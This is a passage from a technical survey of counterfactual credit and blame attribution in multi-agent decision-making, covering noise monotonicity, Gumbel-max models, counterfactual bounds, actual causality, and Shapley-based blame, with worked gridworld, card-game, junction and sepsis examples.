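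Running the later agents again takes few resources compared with testing each result, and COSAC avoids the tests by fitting a formula for the reward to the existing episodes. In its simplest form, the formula adds one term per agent. On an artificial task with 16 agents, COSAC's credits had about one-thirtieth of the squared error of a signal shared by the whole team, and about half the squared error of C3's credits. The advantage in learning was smaller and depended on team size. With ten agents, the average shortfall from the best possible reward was 0.102, against 0.125 for the shared signal, but with two agents the shared signal was slightly better.

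The choice of formula matters when agents' actions interact. In one game, two agents win a point if their numbers are both odd or both even and lose one otherwise, so neither number has value by itself. COSAC learned more slowly with one term per agent than with the shared signal: its average shortfall was 0.144, compared with 0.104. Adding terms for pairs of actions reduced its shortfall to 0.084.

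In an experiment on programming tasks, four language models acted as planner, implementer, reviewer and finalizer. The team's reward was the fraction of tests that the final program passed. Over ten tasks with three runs each, COSAC reduced the average shortfall during training by 61% compared with the shared signal. One task accounted for 81% of the improvement in average reward, and without that task the reduction in shortfall was 24%. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of the 30 pairs of runs, so the benefit was mostly faster learning.

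## How much does the answer depend on assumptions about luck?

A log that lists each agent's penalties separately shows who lost which points, but not what those agents would have lost elsewhere. The figure of +19.55 for picking up the green object depends on a rule for inferring actor 2's luck in the green corridor from its luck in the pink one. Other rules fit the gridworld's probabilities equally well and give different answers.

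### A penalty with two possible outcomes

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel by the north road or the south road. On each road, there is a 10-point toll on half of all days, at random. Today the robot took the north road and paid. How much would it have saved by taking the south road? At least three causal models fit these facts:

| Tolls on the two roads | Both | North only | South only | Neither | Points saved today |
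|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same days | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Never on the same day | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 10 |
| Unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5 on average |

In every row, each road has a toll on half of the days. The robot takes only one road a day, so a longer log would make the two averages more precise but would never show whether both roads had a toll on the same day. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that experiments don't solve this problem either. If we tossed a coin every morning to choose the road, we would still learn only the two averages.

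The averages do set limits. Let p be the probability of a toll on the road the robot took and q the probability on the other road. Given that the robot paid, the probability that it would also have paid on the other road is at least

max( 0, (p + q − 1) / p )

and at most

min( 1, q / p )

The two kinds of toll day can overlap by at most the smaller of p and q, and by at least p + q − 1, because the share of days with either kind of toll can't exceed 1. Dividing these limits by p, the probability of the recorded toll, gives the range for the chance that today is both kinds of toll day. With p = q = 0.5, the range is 0 to 1, so p and q don't narrow down that chance at all. With p = q = 0.9, it is 0.89 to 1. For a given q, the range widens as the recorded event becomes rarer, so the probabilities are least useful for explaining unlucky episodes, which people most want explained.

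Epidemiologists often get a single answer by assuming monotonicity. Here, that means assuming that the south road, which has fewer tolls on average, never has a toll on a day when the north road is free. If the south road has a toll one day in five and the north road one day in two, the robot that paid on the north road would also have paid on the south road with probability 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which is the upper limit. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* acknowledges that such assumptions may be plausible but that nobody can test them.

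### Ranking the outcomes

Noise monotonicity, the ranking rule from the worked episode, extends this idea to any number of outcomes. Suppose that X = f(c, U), where c stands for the circumstances and U for the luck, and choose a ranking of the possible values of X. Then X is noise-monotonic if, for all circumstances c and any two values u₁ < u₂,

f(c, u₁) ≤ f(c, u₂)

where ≤ means "ranks no higher than". Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this is enough to identify agent-specific effects. If every state and action is noise-monotonic under a known ranking, and the noise terms are independent, then all the causal models that match the probabilities give the same answer. Their proof uses a formula for the probability that the same luck would produce x₁ in circumstances c₁ and x₂ in circumstances c₂:

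max( 0, min[ P(X ≤ x₁ | c₁), P(X ≤ x₂ | c₂) ] − max[ P(X < x₁ | c₁), P(X < x₂ | c₂) ] )

The joint probability of the two penalties is the length of the overlap between their intervals. At step 12 of the worked episode, the 25-point penalty on the pink cell covers the interval from 0 to 1/3, and the 15-point penalty on the green cell covers the interval from 0 to 0.2, so the overlap is 0.2. We know the pink-cell penalty occurred, so we divide 0.2 by its probability, 1/3, to get the earlier probability of 0.6.

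Noise monotonicity puts no restriction on observable behaviour. For any multi-agent Markov decision process, we can arrange the outcomes between 0 and 1 according to any ranking without changing their probabilities. Logs therefore provide no evidence for or against noise monotonicity, or for one ranking over another.

Penalties have an obvious ranking from worst to best, but the states of a patient or the moves of a robot often don't. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes:

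| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the recorded action | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The recorded outcome is 2. The alternative action would certainly have led to outcome 3 if we rank the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4, and to outcome 4 if we rank them 1, 2, 4, 3.

Triantafyllou and colleagues measured how much error a wrong ranking causes in a simulation where the correct one was known. Six agents cross a graph by moving up, down or straight ahead, and succeed if they end up evenly spread over the final nodes. Across 854 alternative actions in failed episodes, some wrong rankings of the three moves caused large errors in the agent-specific effects, but the exact reverse of the correct ranking caused only small ones. This is because reversing the ranking and replacing U with 1 − U leaves every counterfactual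 the same. Those small errors probably came from estimating each effect with only 100 samples.

### Gumbel-max models and fresh draws

The first ranking in the four-outcome example gives a strange result. The alternative action makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before, yet the result changes from 2 to 3. Oberst and Sontag rule this out with a condition they call counterfactual stability. If outcome i happened, the alternative may change it to outcome j only if

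p′(j) / p(j) > p′(i) / p(i)

where p and p′ are the probabilities under the recorded action and the alternative. For outcome 3 the ratio is 0.83 and for outcome 2 it is 1, so the change is not allowed. Outcome 4 has a ratio of 2.5, so a change to 4 is possible.

This condition doesn't give a single answer by itself, but the Gumbel-max model satisfies it and does give one. The model draws a separate random number G(s) for each possible next state s, from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. The environment then moves to the state with the largest value of

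log P(s | current state, action) + G(s)

This also reproduces any set of probabilities, and it needs no ranking. For a counterfactual, a program samples values of G that fit the record and then replaces the probabilities with those of the alternative action. In the four-outcome example, the outcome has about a 77% chance of staying at 2 and about a 23% chance of changing to 4.

The Gumbel-max model can also give odd results. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives the example of a process that moves from its starting state to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From a different starting state, it would move to state 0 with probability 0.4 or state 2 with probability 0.6. Suppose it starts in the first state and moves to state 1. This gives no reason to change the probabilities for the second, since states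 0 and 2 were equally likely from the first and neither occurred. But the Gumbel-max model changes them to 0.35 and 0.65.

In a third approach, Li and colleagues draw a new result in their replays whenever the state or action differs from the record, which amounts to assuming that luck in one set of circumstances is independent of luck in any other. They note that this assumption limits only the choice of causal model, not the decision process. The same is true of the other two approaches.

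### The gridworld episode under other assumptions

We can now recalculate the effect of actor 2 picking up the green object. These calculations are our own and again use the published reward table and log, without discounting.

If luck belongs to the cell instead of the actor and the time step, bad luck on the pink cells says nothing about the green ones. Actor 2's expected penalty in the green corridor is then the ordinary average of 40 points, and the effect is

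330 − 6.0 − 70 − 40 − 183.2 = **+30.80**

If we redraw penalties whenever the joint state differs from the record, actor 1's penalties change too. The joint state includes the object that actor 2 is carrying, so it never matches the record after step 3. We therefore replace actor 1's recorded 70 penalty points with the average of 60, and the effect is **+40.80**. This is the average effect of −9.2 plus the 50 points by which the team's penalties were worse than expected. The effect attributed to actor 2's choice therefore includes all of the team's bad luck, even the 10 points from actor 1's penalties.

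The Gumbel-max model can give either result, depending on how we define an outcome. If an outcome is the next joint state, the recorded run could not have reached any state in which actor 2 carried a green object, so the record contains no information about the relevant values of G, and the effect is +40.80. If we instead model each actor's penalty separately, with the size of the penalty as the outcome, actor 1's penalties stay as recorded. Given actor 2's record, penalties of 5 and 15 points on the green cells are less likely by the same amount, so the average is still 10 per cell and the effect is +30.80.

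We can look for the lowest and highest effects that any rule would allow, without choosing one rule. Suppose first that luck is independent from step to step and actor 1's penalties stay as recorded. The effect is then highest when luck reverses between corridors, so that the worst luck on pink is the best luck on green. In that case, actor 2's expected penalties on the four green cells are 10, 7, 6.25 and 5.5 points.

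| Assumption | Actor 1's penalties | Actor 2's penalties with green | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck keeps its rank | −70 | −51.25 | +19.55 |
| Luck belongs to the cell | −70 | −40 | +30.80 |
| New draws when the joint state differs | −60 | −40 | +40.80 |
| Luck reverses | −70 | −28.75 | +42.05 |
| Lowest effect if actor 1's luck may change | −100 | −51.25 | −10.45 |
| Highest effect if actor 1's luck may change | −20 | −28.75 | +92.05 |

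With actor 1's penalties fixed, the effect is between +19.55 and +42.05. Green would have helped on average under every rule of this kind, although the largest gain is more than twice the smallest. The ranking rule gives the smallest gain because it assumes that actor 2 would have been unlucky in the green corridor too. If actor 2 had drawn 5 points on every pink cell, the ranking rule would give an effect of −37.95, and other rules could give effects as low as −60.45. In both cases, the ranking rule attributes the least of the result to the choice.

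If actor 1's luck may also change, the range is −10.45 to +92.05, and we can no longer tell whether green would have helped. In the worked episode, we ruled this out by assuming that actor 2's choice doesn't affect actor 1's luck, but the probabilities of the joint process don't require that assumption. Single-agent methods never needed it because a lone agent has no teammates.

Even the wide range holds only if luck is independent from step to step. If actor 2 had the same luck throughout the episode, its bad luck on the pink cells would also be evidence about step 11, where we have so far used the ordinary average. With actor 1's penalties fixed and the ranking rule applied, the effect would be +17.30, just below the narrower range. Persistent luck is unlikely in a gridworld but common in medicine, where a patient may be frailer than the recorded vital signs suggest.

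### Bounds for longer problems

The gridworld range is easy to calculate because no agent's route depends on the penalties. In most problems, a different result at one step changes the decisions at the next, so we need bounds on every counterfactual transition.

A general method represents each piece of luck as a complete list of next states, one for every combination of state and action. A causal model is a set of weights on these lists, and a program searches for the weights that make a counterfactual probability as low or as high as possible while reproducing the known probabilities. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|^(|S| × |A|) lists, which is 10⁴⁰ for ten states and four actions.

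Lally and colleagues prove that the search is unnecessary in a Markov decision process whose states are fully observed, because they can calculate each limit directly from a few known probabilities. Without further assumptions, the exact limits are the same as those for the two roads, where p is now the probability of the recorded transition and q the probability of the alternative one.

These limits can be too wide to be useful, so they also assume counterfactual stability and a condition of their own, counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that the recorded result can't be less likely in the counterfactual than it was originally, and a result that was possible but didn't happen can't be more likely. In their three-state example, the limits are 0 and 1 without assumptions, and stability doesn't narrow them. Adding monotonicity gives exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

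Both assumptions apply only when the recorded and alternative actions can lead to some of the same states. In our gridworld they can't, because actor 2 carries a different object, so the range remains −10.45 to +92.05.

A program can use the bounds to find the policy with the best guaranteed return, which is the expected return under the least favourable probabilities they allow. Lally and colleagues compared such policies with policies based on the Gumbel-max model in five single-agent environments. The first two are versions of their own gridworld, and another, Frozen Lake, is also a navigation task.

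| Environment | Average width of bounds, no assumptions | Average width, both assumptions | Guaranteed return, bounds | Guaranteed return, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, less random | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
| Gridworld, more random | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft control | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 |

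The policies based on bounds were certain to do at least as well on this measure because they maximise it. The size of the gap is more informative, since it shows how much a policy can lose by relying on the Gumbel-max model when that model is wrong. The widths show that the two assumptions remove little of the uncertainty. In the more random gridworld, a counterfactual probability could still typically vary by more than half of the range from 0 to 1.

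Lally and colleagues also checked their bounds against the true average return of a new policy. Averaged over many episodes, the bounds contained the true value, and the Gumbel-max estimate was close to it. This check is useful for finding programming errors, but any causal model that reproduces the probabilities would pass it, so it can't show which model is right about a particular episode.

### When the probabilities are also uncertain

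These bounds assume that we know the transition probabilities exactly, but in practice we usually have to estimate them from data. A follow-up by Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, replaces each probability with a confidence interval. When the two actions lead to entirely different states, for example, the upper limit is

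min( 1, highest plausible q / lowest plausible p )

If the intervals contain all the true probabilities with 90% confidence, the resulting bounds contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence. The upper bounds are exact. Some lower bounds are looser than necessary when the actions share possible next states, but this had little effect on the resulting policies in tests.

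The method lets us separate the uncertainty that more data would remove from the uncertainty that it wouldn't. In the less random gridworld, Lally and colleagues calculated the average bounds on a policy's counterfactual return using different amounts of data:

| Simulated episodes used to estimate the probabilities | Lower bound | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
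| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 | 138 |

With a million episodes, the width is close to its limit of 138 points. More data cannot reduce it below that limit, because the remaining uncertainty is about the causal model.

Lally and colleagues also look for the smallest number of actions that would have had to change to guarantee a given expected return. In one gridworld episode that ended in a fire, changing one action would usually have kept the agent out of the fire, but the agent would never have reached the goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal more than 60% of the time, even under an unfavourable causal model. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary. An investigator who relied on that model could conclude that a single decision caused a failure, even though changing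 that decision alone might not have prevented it.

### Why bounded shares need not add up

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using bounds in their decomposition when noise monotonicity is doubtful, but warn that the shares may then no longer add up to the total. The penalties in the worked episode show why. With actor 1's luck fixed and actor 2's luck independent at each step, the ranges are:

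| Part of the effect on penalties | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Total agent-specific effect | −82.5 | −37.5 |
| Reverse state-specific effect | −153.75 | −86.25 |
| Total counterfactual effect | +48.75 | +71.25 |

Under any single causal model, the first row minus the second equals the third. But if we only have the ranges of the two parts, we can only say that their difference is between +3.75 and +116.25. This is far wider than the true range of the total, because the extremes of the two parts can come from different causal models. Shapley shares have the same problem, since they are averages of many such differences. An investigator can calculate the shares separately for several complete models, so that they add up within each model, or report the true range of each share and accept that the ranges won't add up.

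### Testing other rankings

In the sepsis study, Triantafyllou and colleagues had to choose rankings for the patient's states and the agents' actions. To test whether this choice mattered, they repeated the analysis with five other randomly chosen sets of rankings. Each time, the average division of the effect among the AI, the clinician and the patient's response looked much the same, and it changed with the clinician's trust in the AI in much the same way.

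This is good evidence that the average pattern doesn't depend on one ranking. It is weaker evidence about individual patients, because large differences between episodes can disappear in an average. Five sets are also a small sample, since the eight treatments alone can be ranked in 40,320 ways. All five satisfy noise monotonicity, so the test doesn't cover models in which luck reverses or starts afresh after a change of treatment.

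The researchers also repeated their estimates with ten random seeds and found a small standard error. This shows that 100 samples are enough to find the answer under the chosen causal model, but a different model could give a different answer with equally little variation.

### Simulators that can be reset

For agents that run entirely in a simulator, there may be nothing to infer. FLARE, the wildfire simulator, saves the state of its random number generator, so a replay gives the answer directly. Similarly, the gridworld's designers made its penalties noise-monotonic, so +19.55 is the correct answer for that program.

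If the simulator stands in for a hospital or a real fire, the problem returns. Its programmers used random numbers to reproduce the right probabilities, and they could have done so in many ways. In the four-outcome example, listing the outcomes in a different order in the code would change the counterfactual result from 3 to 4 without changing any probability.

The answer also depends on how the program draws random numbers. Suppose both actors shared one stream of random numbers, and the gridworld drew a number only when an actor stepped on a coloured cell, always drawing for actor 1 first. With the green object, actor 2 reaches its first coloured cell at step 11 instead of step 12. It would get the number that actor 1 got at step 12 in the recorded run, and every later number would go to a different actor or step.

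Actor 1 would then receive the numbers that gave actor 2 its 25-point penalties at steps 12 and 13, and its own penalties would rise from 70 to 100 points. Actor 2's expected penalties in the green corridor would be 10, 7, 13.75 and 14.5 points. The effect of picking up green would be

330 − 6.0 − 100 − 45.25 − 183.2 = **−4.45**

An exact replay would therefore suggest that green would have made the result slightly worse. This would happen only because of the order in which the program assigns random numbers. The expected effect would again be +19.55 with a separate number for each actor at each time step, and it would be +30.80 with a separate number for each cell.

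## How is blame divided when several agents could have prevented the outcome?

The simplest test for blame, which lawyers call the but-for test, is to change one action and check whether the outcome would still have occurred. In a team, this can put the blame on everyone or no one, depending on which outcome we check. In the yard, both robots were in the strip, the inspector was on duty and the team scored −10. Either robot could have kept the score from falling below zero by going round, so under this test each is fully to blame for the negative score. But neither is to blame for the team being fined at all, because a single robot in the strip still costs the team 10 points, so neither could have prevented a fine alone.

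### Causes that need a contingency

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) retells a standard example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw doesn't count as a cause under the but-for test, even though her rock broke the bottle.

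Halpern and Judea Pearl solve this by applying the but-for test while holding certain other facts, called a contingency, as they were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is an actual cause of the breakage.

In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern extended this idea to a degree of responsibility. To calculate an agent's degree, we find the smallest set of actions, including any in the contingency, that would have had to be different to prevent the outcome. We then divide the number of the agent's own causal actions in the set by the size of the set. If several sets tie for smallest, we use the one that gives the agent the highest degree. Each robot in the yard has a degree of 1 for the score below zero and 1/2 for the fine. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, because they measure how close each agent came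 to being decisive.

### When agents react to each other

A contingency is harder to choose when one agent's action depends on what another did earlier. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies teams in which each agent sees only part of the situation and acts on what it has seen so far. It uses two stories about poison to explain the difficulty.

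In one story, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water is still clean. He poisons it at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. If he had held back at first, he would have poisoned the water later, so the victim survives only if both decisions change. The but-for cause of death is therefore the poisoning together with the later decision not to poison, which is absurd. Halpern and Pearl's definition avoids this by holding the second decision fixed, which identifies the poisoning alone as the cause.

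Their definition gives the wrong answer in the other story. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. If we hold the poison in the wine fixed and put the antidote there instead, the victim lives, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death. But the assassin would have reacted to any choice the bodyguard made, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

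Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that handles both stories. It starts with a minimal set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome, then compares what each agent knew in the recorded run with what it would have known in the altered run. Actions for which the agent's information stays the same are the actual cause, and the others are the contingency. The assassin's later restraint is a contingency because in the altered run he would have found clean water instead of poisoned water. The bodyguard's action is not in the minimal set for the second story because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

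The example of the assassin with two chances also shows a loophole in the degree of responsibility: a more determined assassin counts as less responsible. An assassin who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because two of his actions must change, while one who would have given up has a degree of 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues close the loophole by not counting an agent's own contingency actions, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. They also average over all the minimal sets, with adjustable weights, instead of using only one.

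### Nineteen ways to win a card game

The researchers tested these definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Two teams of two players hold cards numbered from 1 upwards. In each round, everyone plays a card for a prize, and the team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize's value. One team consisted of the agents under study. For each game size from four to eight cards, the researchers analysed 50 games that these agents failed to win.

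In one five-card game, the prizes came up in descending order, all four players matched them every time, and the game ended 0–0. The agents could have won through 19 different minimal sets of changes. Agent 0 could have won the game alone by opening with a 1 or a 2 instead of a 5. Agent 1 could have opened with a 1, 2 or 3, but only if somebody also played differently in a later round. Chockler and Halpern's rule therefore gives agent 0 a degree of responsibility of 1 and agent 1 a degree of 1/2. The new rule, with equal weight on all 19 sets, gives agent 0 about 0.32 and agent 1 about 0.61, because agent 1 had more ways to change the result, although none was as simple as agent 0's. The two rules rank the agents in opposite orders, and the game provides no basis for deciding which rule is right.

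The definitions of a cause also disagreed often. With six cards, the two agents make 12 decisions between them. In at least half of those games, Halpern and Pearl's definition counted as causes two or more decisions that the new definition would treat as contingencies. The but-for test did so for three or more decisions. The largest total change in the agents' degrees from correcting these cases in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the rule. The experiment shows how much the definition matters, but it can't show that the new one is better, because the researchers measured these changes against conditions they had proposed themselves.

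Checking every combination of changes soon becomes impractical. Triantafyllou and Radanovic use Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing technique that explores promising branches more often. At each branch, the search picks a time step, an agent and an alternative action, then either tests the changes so far or adds another. Once it finds a set of changes that is enough to win, it can skip the larger sets that contain it, since they can't be minimal. The search favours sets that would give an agent a high degree of responsibility or bring the team closer to winning.

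In ten-card versions of Euchre and Spades, the search found the exact degrees within 420,000 simulated steps for Euchre and 350,000 for Spades. An exhaustive search of a single game could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades. The degrees are exact only when considering sets of up to four changes, a limit the researchers set to keep the explanations readable.

The search was less successful when the program had to infer the luck of the game. In that case, the program averaged the degrees over ten samples of luck that fitted the record, using the Gumbel-max model. More than 75% of runs came within 0.25 of the correct degrees on a scale from 0 to 1. In many games, unlimited computing time would not have eliminated the error, because the record didn't contain enough information about the luck.

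### Blame for a policy

A degree of responsibility describes one episode. The owner of a team may instead want to know whose policy holds the team back on average. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, define the amount of blame to divide as the shortfall, the best possible average return minus the team's actual average return. For each group of agents, they calculate how much of the shortfall the group could recover by improving its own policies while everyone else's stayed the same. They then compare five rules:

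- Marginal contribution blames each agent for what it could recover alone.
- The Shapley value averages what the agent adds over all orders of joining.
- The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, averages what the agent adds to every possible group, with equal weight on each group.
- Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than that group could recover.
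- Average participation, the researchers' own rule, divides what each group could recover equally among the members who can make a difference, and averages over all groups.

All five give no blame to an agent that could never help any group recover more. They differ in their other properties:

| Property | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
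|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the shortfall | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Total blame equals the shortfall | no | yes | no | no | weaker form |
| No group gets more blame than it could recover | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Equal agents get equal blame | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Blame depends only on what the agent adds to each group | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| An agent's blame never rises when it improves the team's return | yes | no | no | no | weaker form |

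One of their experiments shows how much these differences matter. Four agents with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 earn a reward if the agents who choose to act have a large enough combined weight. At the start, none of them acts. The required weight is 1, 7, 9 or 10, so that at least one, two, three or all four agents must act. Any group can then recover either the whole shortfall or nothing, and the total blame follows from the definitions:

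| Agents needed | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 125% | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 75% | 0% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 7% |

Marginal contribution applies the but-for test to policies, and it fails in the same way. It assigns full blame for the shortfall to every agent that could have prevented it alone, but no blame to anyone when prevention required two agents to act together.

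### Why no rule keeps every property

The Shapley value can give agents a bad incentive because it sometimes raises an agent's blame for helping the team, though it otherwise looks like the best choice. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that any rule will sometimes do this if it assigns exactly the whole shortfall, treats equal agents equally, and assigns no blame to agents that make no difference.

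Their proof uses two agents that each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 points if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Every other combination earns 0.9. If both choose 0, either could have earned the team the full 2 points by choosing 2, so equal treatment splits the 2-point shortfall into a blame of 1 each. If agent 1 then switches to 1, the shortfall falls to 1.1. Agent 2 can no longer reduce it, so agent 1 gets all 1.1 and has raised its own blame by improving the result.

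This seems reasonable as an explanation, because Agent 1 left its teammate no way to help and became the only agent that could fix the remaining loss. But it creates a perverse incentive, since an agent that wanted to avoid blame would go back to earning the team nothing. The researchers found a similar effect in a gridworld where one agent can override another at a cost. Marginal contribution and average participation gave the overriding agent its lowest blame when it acted on a correct model of its partner, but the Shapley value did not.

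All five rules also assume that we know every agent's policy. In practice, investigators have to estimate policies from logs, and an error about one agent can increase another's blame. When Triantafyllou and colleagues treated the estimates as exact, the Shapley value typically blamed an agent too much. Using the plausible joint policy with the highest return keeps the total blame from being too high, but can still blame an individual agent too much. A safer method gives each agent the lowest blame it would get under any plausible policy. The researchers call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person.

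The drawback is that much of the blame disappears as the uncertainty grows. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame to anyone, even when the uncertainty was small. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that agents who get too little blame have less reason to improve.

### Two cars at an icy junction

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the probability of a bad outcome among the agents. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction from different directions and crash unless at least one stops. Braking fails to stop car 1 with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6.

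Suppose neither brakes. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib hold that group's behaviour fixed and assume that any other car does its best to prevent a crash:

| Cars that still drive on | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| car 1 only | 0.6 |
| car 2 only | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

Averaging over the two orders gives

blame of car 1 = ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

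blame of car 2 = ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Car 1 gets more blame because its brakes were more likely to work. The two cars' shares add up to 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the chance of a crash even if both cars had braked, and neither car is blamed for it.

The same calculation for the other combinations gives:

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Probability of a crash | Blame of car 1 | Blame of car 2 |
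|---|---|---|---|---|
| drives on | drives on | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| drives on | brakes | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| brakes | drives on | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 |
| brakes | brakes | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

If both cars brake and still crash, the rule assigns zero blame to each. This is correct because neither had a better option and the crash was bad luck.

Mu and Najib's rule always agrees with the Shapley rule for policies if the team's return is −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The Shapley rule measures what a group could recover if the others didn't change. Car 1 could have cut the probability of a crash by 0.8 on its own, car 2 by 0.4, and both together by 0.88. Car 1 therefore contributes 0.8 alone and 0.88 − 0.4 = 0.48 when added to car 2, so its Shapley share is (0.8 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.64, as before. Mu and Najib's rule therefore has the same weakness, and can increase an agent's blame when that agent reduces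 the risk.

How we describe the outcome affects blame too. Mu and Najib state that an agent's blame can't fall when we widen the outcome to cover more cases, provided that the outcome remains avoidable. The junction is a counterexample. Suppose that both cars drive on and crash, and the outcome to explain is "car 1 didn't get through the junction", which covers stopping as well as crashing. Braking wouldn't have got car 1 through while car 2 drove on, and if car 2 had braked, car 1's choice to drive on would have got it through. Widening the outcome in this way lowers car 1's blame from 0.64 to 0 and raises car 2's from 0.24 to 0.4.

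### Would the other driver have braked?

The value of 0.6 for car 1 assumes that car 2 would have braked if it had been free to choose again. Real drivers may not meet this ideal standard, and the less care we expect of them, the less blame each car receives. Suppose we replace a car's behaviour with that of an ordinary driver, who brakes at this junction only half the time. The probability of a crash becomes 0.8 if only car 1 is sure to drive on, 0.6 if only car 2 is, and 0.48 if both behave like ordinary drivers. The blame is then 0.36 for car 1 and 0.16 for car 2, with the remaining 0.48 assigned to neither car.

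An ideal standard makes sense for vehicles that a manufacturer can program to brake, but it is harder to defend when meeting it requires information that nobody had. For example, two cars meeting on a narrow road pass safely if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right, and collide otherwise. If they choose differently and crash, each gets a blame of 1/2 because either could have matched the other, even though neither could have known which side the other would choose.

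### Blame for the policy or for the day?

Mu and Najib's figures apply to the cars' strategies, whatever happens on a particular day. Suppose an inspection after the crash shows whether each car's brakes would have held on that patch of ice. We can then divide the blame for the actual crash:

| Brakes that would have held | Probability | Blame of car 1 | Blame of car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cars' | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
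| only car 1's | 0.48 | 1 | 0 |
| only car 2's | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
| neither car's | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Blame for each day, averaged over all days, equals blame for the strategy. But on a particular day, car 2 may deserve all the blame, even though car 1's strategy was worse on average.

The two kinds of blame match here because braking is the safest choice regardless of luck. In the yard, the best choice on a given day depends on whether the inspector is on duty. Sending both robots through the strip gives the best average score, so the shortfall is zero and neither robot's policy deserves blame. Yet their Shapley shares on the day of the fine were 12 and 10 points. If we reviewed every day this way and blamed the robots only when another choice would have been better, they would accumulate an average of 2.2 points of blame per day for following the best possible policy.

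Policy blame is better for deciding whether to retrain or replace an agent. It doesn't depend on luck, so a reckless driver who gets home safely receives as much blame as one who crashes. It also requires only probabilities, not an assumption about what would have happened on a particular occasion. But explaining to a victim's family who could have prevented a particular crash requires episode blame. An accident investigator also needs to examine the episode to find out whether the brakes would have held. Episode blame is subject to all the uncertainty about how chance events would have turned out.

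### What could the agents have foreseen?

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility, which depends on the facts of the case, from blame, which also depends on what the agent believed. In 2019, Friedenberg and Halpern extended this approach to groups whose members could have cooperated to avoid a bad outcome. They judge a group by what it could expect its actions to achieve and use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members.

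In the yard, robot 1 has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the score below zero. Its only information was that the inspector comes one day in ten. With robot 2 in the strip, robot 1's decision to cut through raised the chance of such a score from 0 to 0.1, while going round would certainly have lost 3 points. By this standard, robot 1's blame is at most 0.1.

Foreseeability matters even more in the sepsis episode. The clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10, when vasopressors would probably have saved the treatment. About 26.5% of the effect of that choice passed through the AI's later recommendations. If we assign the rest to the clinician, including the effect that passed through the patient's response to the treatment, the clinician's share is 73.5%.

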